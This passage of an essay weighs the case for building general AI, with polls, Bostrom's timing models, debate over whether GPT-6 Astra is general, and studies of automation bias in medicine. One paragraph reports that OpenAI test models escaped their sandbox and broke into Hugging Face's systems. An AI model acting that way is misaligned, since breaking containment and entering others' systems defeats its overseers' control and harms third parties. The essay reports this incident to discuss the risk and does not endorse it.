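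| YouGov, January | 2,344 British adults | Would you support a law making developers prove AI is safe before release? Would you support outlawing smarter-than-human AI? | 87% for proof of safety, 60% for outlawing |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October | 2,000 US adults | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never happen? | 64% chose one of these |

The questions are shortened. Responses depend heavily on what a question proposes. In YouGov's poll, the same people were 27 percentage points less likely to support a ban than a requirement to prove safety. Pew's question doesn't propose any policy, so its 50% can't count as support for one. The two campaigning groups had a reason to prefer questions that would favour restrictions. Gallup's partner had no such reason, and its poll still found a large majority for keeping the rules.

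The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who want superhuman AI never to exist with people who would accept it once someone proved it safe. The second group doesn't object to an AI that obeys, so the figure doesn't measure how many people accept the arguments of Sparrow or Kulveit. The YouGov and Future of Life Institute questions also concern AI that surpasses people, and someone could want to ban that but welcome a machine about as capable as a good colleague. All four polls predate the advances of 2026, which may have changed people's minds in either direction.

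YouGov also asked about trust, which bears more directly on who should decide. Only 9% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Someone who shares that distrust could still want general AI, as long as somebody else was in charge of it.

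## The case for building general AI

Some of the people building general AI take its dangers seriously. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. He still wants to build general AI because he thinks it could end most of the diseases that people now die of. On this view, people who oppose general AI because it might kill people must also consider the lives it might save.

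### What the builders expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes the benefits of "powerful AI", the term he uses because he dislikes "AGI". He likens it to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is more than human-level general AI, so stopping at human level could be expected to bring only some of the benefits he describes.

Amodei's main prediction is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the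 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that a large supply of brilliant researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

He doubts that they could go a hundred times as fast, because cells can take days to grow and animal experiments can take months. Clinical trials take years, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge studies to detect small effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

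The promised results, as McCarty summarises them in *Levers for Biological Progress*, include preventing and treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Amodei also thinks human lifespan could double to 150. His reason, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, is that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75. This is a weak argument because most of that gain came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges, and slowing old age is a different problem.

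He is less confident about poverty. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and clever advice may do little about corruption or weak institutions. He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He wants democracies to get powerful AI first, partly because he assumes somebody will build it.

OpenAI's leaders emphasise prosperity. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to electricity, which reached people unevenly but eventually changed ordinary life. They want to speed up science and economic growth and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". OpenAI's earlier statement, *AI progress and recommendations*, also promises faster drug development and personalised education, but warns that the economic transition may be very difficult in some ways.

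Of the benefits claimed for general AI, faster science has most clearly begun to appear. In the best example, according to Zvi, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Biology may not speed up as much, because biologists have to wait for cells to grow and mathematicians don't. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, but Amodei himself describes it as a narrow tool.

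AI has not yet produced the cures Amodei predicted. Shimabukuro (2026) checked his medical predictions in June and found faster research but no clinical evidence for the boldest claims. The article was written with ChatGPT's help, so it is a weak source. Even if its finding is correct, it doesn't refute Amodei, because his 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. OpenAI still lists its economic promises as goals, and they could take decades if Narayanan's comparison with factories' slow adaptation to electricity holds.

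### Refusing has victims too

The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *The costs of caution* in 2023, after a critic of a proposed moratorium asked about people with terminal illnesses who couldn't wait. About 150,000 people die every day, and Piper thinks sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and she expects AI could supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. If people would otherwise cure cancer in 2200, they might instead cure it within years of building AI that can do a researcher's job.

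The moral argument for building general AI is that refusing to build it also has consequences. If a ban on general AI delayed a cure for cancer by ten years, people who died of cancer in those years would be victims of the ban, even though nobody could prove which of them the AI would have saved.

One reader replied that medicine already accepts some deaths from delay, since regulators make companies test drugs before selling them and some patients die before a good drug reaches the market. Piper wants AI development to slow down. Her grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few more years, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe seemed too high to her. The argument establishes that delay does harm, and the remaining dispute is about how large that harm is compared with the risk.

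### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying technological progress, counting future people as much as present ones. He was writing about advanced technology in general, which might let people settle other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and many others, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose the chance of more than 10 trillion lives. The figure rises to about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second if computers could run simulated people.

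Bostrom concluded from these numbers that safety matters far more than speed, even though they seem to favor building as fast as possible. A delay would lose only a small fraction of what extinction would. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom valued a one-point cut in that risk more highly than avoiding a 10-million-year delay. Any delay that people could realistically cause would be far shorter, lasting years or decades.

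This calculation should worry people who care about humans in particular, because it might not count the replacement of humanity by happy AI systems as a disaster. Bostrom counted simulated minds, and he defined the disaster to avoid as the loss of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of its potential. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total well-being, might risk human extinction to create the universe full of blissful AIs they imagine.

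Bostrom also considered people who care only about those who exist now or will exist whatever we do. He thought they should give speed much more weight, because people alive today will die of old age unless the technology arrives in time.

### Bostrom's model for people now alive

Bostrom (2026) developed that second view more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die fairly soon.

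His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases expected lifespan when:

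(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

Of course, people could also wait and make the launch safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction each year while people keep dying of other causes. The wait that maximises expected years of life is:

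*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the logarithm is zero or negative, launching immediately is best. For example, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the version with tables that Bostrom posted online.

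| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait before building general AI is short when safety work is very fast, because most of that work is soon done. It can also be short when safety work is very slow, because waiting gains so little. The wait is longest when safety work moves at an intermediate speed.

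Bostrom then adds complications and concludes that the best delays usually stay modest, but in some cases they change greatly with the assumptions. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. Making life after the launch twice as good brings it back to zero, and adding a moderate dislike of gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. Anyone who wants to base a policy on the model would first have to settle these questions about what people value.

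Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after general AI becomes possible, because researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the capability quickly and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military projects, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

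Some AI developers now want to slow down before they reach human-level general AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei has proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. He and Altman had told the Security Council they would delay releases if they saw a threat, although both their companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

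### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose general AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 60 million more deaths. But if the delay cut the chance of general AI killing everyone by 0.75 percentage points, it would also save 60 million lives on average. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

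General AI probably wouldn't prevent every death, and the break-even point falls in proportion.

| Share of deaths general AI would prevent | Lives a one-year delay would cost | Break-even cut in the risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.0075 points |

Suppose the risk is now 5%, the median estimate in Grace's survey of AI researchers, and a year of safety work would reduce it by a tenth, to 4.5%. That reduction would not justify waiting a year if general AI would prevent every death, but it would if general AI would prevent only half of them. Doubt about whether the benefits will arrive also strengthens the case for waiting, because a 10% chance of preventing all deaths is worth as much in this calculation as a certainty of preventing 10% of them.

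Counting years of life can also change the answer. Many of those who die in a given year are old. If general AI would give them 10 more years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from everyone, the break-even point drops from 0.75 to about 0.19 points. But if a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, extinction would also take 1,400 years from each person. The gain and loss per person are then equal, so the break-even point returns to about 0.75. Bostrom's limit of 97% is so much higher because it applies to a choice between launching now and never launching.

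His timing model also overstates the near-term harm of delay, which considerably weakens his case for haste. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. That is more than three times the actual rate, because most people alive today are not yet at much risk of dying. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, his formula gives a wait of 8 months. A death rate of 0.75% gives about 11 years, and a rate of 1%, which allows for today's population growing older, gives about 9 years.

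Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. If we count just one future person for every person alive now, the number of lives lost to extinction doubles and the break-even point halves. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, it falls below one ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Even then, waiting is risky if something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching AGI against these other dangers, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. If a pandemic or war had a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. This is probably the best argument for speed that someone who cares about future generations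 can make, but they would have to be confident that superintelligence would make the world safer.

### Objections and replies

An obvious objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it assumes the benefits. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic said that if we assume only AI can give people immortality, and that humanity should gamble almost anything for it, then of course we should build the AI. Defenders can reply that the benefits and the catastrophe are both forecasts, since nobody can demonstrate a machine's benefits before it exists and nobody has demonstrated the catastrophe either. However, people can end a delay but may not be able to undo a launch. This favours caution when the forecasts are this poor, though it doesn't help anyone who dies waiting.

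Other critics say medicine may not need general AI. If specialised tools could provide nine-tenths of the cures, general AI would add only the last tenth, so delaying it would be justified even if the delay reduced the risk by much less. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would make a longer wait sensible, though he notes that progress on them has been slow. Amodei would say that a tool for analysing data can't speed up biology enough, because the large gains come from an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing the experiments.

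Jan Kulveit, who also wrote about gradual disempowerment, objected that people want more than long and healthy lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he had examined one part of a plausible moral view and did not endorse it as the whole. This is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it means nobody should quote the 97% as a risk worth taking.

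The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One critic feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A reader replied that the rich would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. The critic thought some people would want to dominate others anyway. If such a future is at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than Bostrom's figures, though nobody knows by how much.

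A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but launching general AI, or refusing to launch it, would impose a choice on everyone. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight would favor a shorter wait.

But people in those groups may not want the gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom and Amodei, calls their position abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader of Piper's essay who had thought about the question while his wife was dying also favoured caution, even if it meant people like her would not benefit.

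## Whether today's systems are narrow or general

Dennett's warning about mistaking limited AI for general AI assumes that the AI is limited. That was easy to accept in 2019, when the obvious examples were AlphaGo and Watson. By late 2026, four academics had argued in *Nature* that AI had reached human-level intelligence, and the president of OpenAI had said he thought his company had built AGI. Many specialists disagreed.

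### OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, but added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

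Brockman particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer. Franzen (2026) explains in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that engineers used to build a separate connection between a model and each program it needed. Astra can instead use the same screens and menus as a person. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

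A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, so it is hard to say what would prove them wrong.

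Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports two Australian specialists' views on whether Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans an AI has to be "smarter" than, at what, and with what tools. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by.

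Walsh's objection depends on how AGI is defined. A childish failure would matter if AGI has to match people at everything, but not if it only has to outperform them at most paid work, as in OpenAI's charter. Johnson's objection is more general, but it counts just as much against anyone who says Astra definitely isn't AGI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The research and advisory firm Forrester argues in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten look more like tests for superintelligence. Forrester thinks Astra meets the firm's own definition of first-stage AGI, which only requires a system to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. That bar is so low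 that a very good narrow system might clear it.

### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The most impressive evidence for Astra's generality is its score on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9%. Earlier leading models had scored only about 1%, according to Forrester.

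ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. It also invented a compact notation to record where objects were in each game and which moves had to come next.

However, Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, but at most 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

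ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports that some independent researchers warn that Astra's record scores rely on heavy optimisation of its prompts. Still, Astra's score of 62.7% is hard to reconcile with calling it narrow. AlphaGo needed long training to play one game, whereas Astra picked up the rules of unfamiliar games as it played.

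### The argument that human-level AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the language models of the time were already AGI. Their main point, as Erika Johnson summarises it for the University of California, is that people demand more of machines than of one another. No human knows everything or is good at every mental task, and people have false memories much as models make things up. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a general intelligence doesn't need a working body.

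Chen and colleagues judge intelligence by three increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as winning a gold medal at an academic olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought that frontier models had reached the first two levels and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. Nine months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is at least a strong candidate for the third level, although Alpöge guided the approach.

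Several replies deny that performance of this kind shows intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do. For language models we do have another explanation, which is that engineers built them to predict text, and Vannacci thinks it is enough without any mention of understanding.

People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained exactly how the brain produces behaviour, yet this reply oddly implies that they would not. Dennett thought all comprehension was made of parts that comprehend nothing, so he would have had no reason to accept Vannacci's argument. Nor can anyone tell which problems a model can solve just from knowing that it predicts text. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, says engineers don't understand why their methods worked so well.

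Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects to functionalism, the theory behind the *Nature* comment. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. The dispute is close to Searle's old one. It matters for whether Astra has a mind, but much less for whether a hospital should rely on Astra.

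*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticizes the *Nature* comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The distinction matters because many readers now associate "AGI" with systems that can replace most workers. Chen and colleagues were not claiming that today's systems can do this, and they explicitly reject profitability as a test.

The most practically important reply is that doing well on particular tasks, however hard, is not enough to show general intelligence. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* makes this argument, and Mitchell gives a good reason for it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. Among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, so an examiner who sees a student solve hard equations can safely assume that the student can do simple sums. AI systems have much more uneven abilities, performing like experts on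 some tasks but failing at others that people find similar or easier.

Mitchell's example is a word problem about someone who picks kiwis on three days. When Apple researchers added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, several models did much worse. These were older models, and newer ones may no longer make this mistake. But the example still illustrates a serious problem with judging machines by human standards, which work only if abilities go together as they do in people. Chen and colleagues can fairly say that intelligence doesn't have to follow the human pattern. If so, a gold medal in mathematics is weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than it would be of a teenager's.

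### Scoring ten abilities

Testing each ability separately avoids some of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each of their ten abilities into narrower ones, which share that ability's ten points. General knowledge, for instance, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A tester then gives the model tasks adapted from psychologists' tests of people, such as saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Anyone can do this by hand and use better tests as they appear.

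Testing the abilities separately makes it less likely that a strength in one will hide a weakness in another. The results show how uneven the gains were between two generations of OpenAI's models.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
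| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained most of its 30 extra points in reasoning, mathematics, hearing, and reading and writing, but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

Adding up the points still lets full marks in mathematics make up for a zero in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a stricter calculation. It combines several kinds of average, some of which let strengths offset weaknesses much less than an ordinary average does. GPT-5 scores about 24% on this measure. Which total is fairer depends on what the score is for. A person who could not form new memories would still be intelligent in many ways, but could hold very few jobs.

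These scores are out of date, but the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a capability index. The index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This confirms that models have improved, but the index can't be converted into an AGI score.

The score of zero for storing memories may reflect the most persistent gap. Forrester notes that what Astra learned during the ARC-AGI-3 games disappeared at the end of the run. Huxiu likewise reports that Astra could not build up the notation it invented from one task to the next.

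### Current evidence of breadth and of uneven ability

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50% of the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

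These tasks are mostly software, so the time horizon measures depth in one area better than it measures breadth. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds a second area, and Claude can't have copied it from its training data, because nobody had found one in more than 160 years of trying. But mathematics has a lot in common with software, especially in that a computer can often check the result. Similar depth in, say, running a school would be better evidence that a system was general.

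A 50% success rate is also a low standard for many jobs. Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone on tasks of about 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only on tasks of about 70 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs four successes out of five would have to give it tasks about a tenth as long.

Some of the best evidence of uneven ability comes from inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are technical jobs at the same company, so an outsider might well expect an agent that is good at one to be reasonably good at the other.

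Astra's benchmark results vary too. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. These scores are weaker evidence than OpenAI's figures, because some benchmarks are harder than others and a person might do badly on all three.

The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. A company's systems can do many things between them without any one system doing them all. Within days of the AGI claims, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

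None of this evidence fits the word "narrow", since these models plainly carry their skill from one task to another, but they don't yet reliably match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Huxiu argues that if AGI had arrived, nobody would still be disputing it. That seems too quick, since people who mean different things by AGI could go on arguing forever. "Mistaking narrow for general" no longer describes well what goes wrong when people trust a frontier model too much. It still describes what can go wrong with the many narrow systems in use, such as a program that reads only one kind of medical scan.

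### Overrating and underrating

People can overrate a broad but uneven system by crediting it with an ability it lacks, or underrate it by treating a capable agent as a mere tool.

Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. It fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests uncritically, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The people behind the shop may have regarded it partly as an experiment. But a less cautious owner could easily overrate such a system, because one that writes like an experienced manager also seems able to judge when to refuse a request.

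Underrating AI systems led to a different kind of harm in the summer of 2026. As Fried recounts, OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped from their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It is usually enough to check whether a tool's answers are right, but with an agent one also has to ask what it might do to get them. OpenAI used a sandbox, so it can't have thought the models were harmless, but it underestimated what they could do. Because of Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI later delayed its release for extra safety tests.

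The same person can make both mistakes about the same system. A shop owner might let an AI agent negotiate the lease because it writes good emails, and also give it the password to the business's bank account because it is "only software". Better evidence about the agent's judgement would help the owner decide whether to trust it with the lease, but protecting the bank account requires limiting what the agent can access, however well it negotiates.

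Correcting one mistake can therefore encourage the other. People who hear only that AI is clueless have little reason to guard against what it might do, while people who hear only that it is powerful enough to break into other companies may trust it to run a shop. Dennett's description of "clueless machines" was fair to the systems he knew, but it would be a poor guide to how securely Astra should be contained.

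### Dennett's warning without "narrow" and "general"

Dennett's warning can be restated as a rule that doesn't depend on whether current systems count as general. Nobody should give a system more authority over a task than its competence at that task justifies. An agent that monitors training runs well would get authority to monitor them, but it would get no authority over the code that serves models until it had shown it could write that code.

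In this form, the warning still applies despite the progress of 2026, and in one respect it matters more than before. AlphaGo could only play Go, so nobody was tempted to ask it for advice about a mortgage. A frontier model answers almost any question fluently, including ones it is bad at, and its success elsewhere makes its answers more convincing.

The restated warning is harder to apply than it sounds. A success rate alone doesn't establish competence at a task, because how reliable a system must be depends on how much harm a failure would do and whether anyone would catch it. An agent that succeeds half the time may be very useful for drafting code that an engineer will test, but even an 80% success rate would be unacceptable for calculating drug doses. Some tasks are also too broad to judge as a whole. Running a shop includes ordering stock, paying rent and deciding who gets time off,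 and a good average across these would hide a failure at one of them that ruins the business.

Measurements also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, so a rule based on the March figures would have been too strict by October. A new model can get worse at something its predecessor did well, so operators would have to retake Dennett's licensing exam for every major release. This would be a nuisance, but pilots already retrain when they change aircraft.

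Dennett wanted an objection to general AI, and the restated rule does not contain one. If a system became competent at every task, the rule would allow people to give it authority over every task. To object, Dennett would have to rely on his separate argument that an artificial agent has too little to lose to be a responsible partner. Weizenbaum would reject the restated rule outright, because he thought a machine should not be a judge however good its judgements were.

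It also covers only the danger of overrating a system. Nobody gave OpenAI's models authority to enter Hugging Face's systems, so a rule about how much authority to grant would not have stopped them. Preventing that kind of harm requires a separate rule that bases the strength of the barriers around a system on what it can do, even when its assigned task is trivial.

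## Evidence that people trust machines beyond their competence

Dennett predicted that people would trust machines too much, an idea psychologists had already been testing for years. They call it automation bias when people accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence, or stop looking for errors because a machine is there to find them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

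### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when a writer accepts a spellchecker's wrong correction. They make errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a writer doesn't reread a page because nothing on it is underlined.

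Errors of omission are harder to guard against than wrong advice, because nothing prompts the user to look again when the machine fails to flag a problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which faulty computer prompts led people reading mammograms to miss cancers they had spotted without the computer.

Two reviews shaped the field before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both over-reliance and the failure to check to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs to do pays least attention to the one a machine usually gets right. This is sensible most of the time, so good intentions alone are unlikely to stop it. Goddard and colleagues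 (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors. They found that wrong advice led to wrong decisions, and that the effect depended partly on how the software presented its advice and how much work the advice took to check.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

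| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The exact figures probably don't apply in hospitals, because users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms.

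### Doctors who received wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw its real recommendations, and the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

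The doctors offered flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to use ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of each group consulted it.

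The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI assistant's suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but a computer decided at random whether the doctor could see them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see it.

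So most of the apparent deference in this study was doctors and software independently making the same mistake. The remaining 17 points were not statistically significant, and with only 13 doctors the study was too small to show whether they deferred to the software. Overall, doctors did better with the assistant, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, against 62.3% without it. One of the study's listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant.

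*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment, which used a model's own mistakes instead of planted ones. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the rest saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when GPT-4 was wrong.

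| Format of the advice | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five possible diagnoses | 63–80% |

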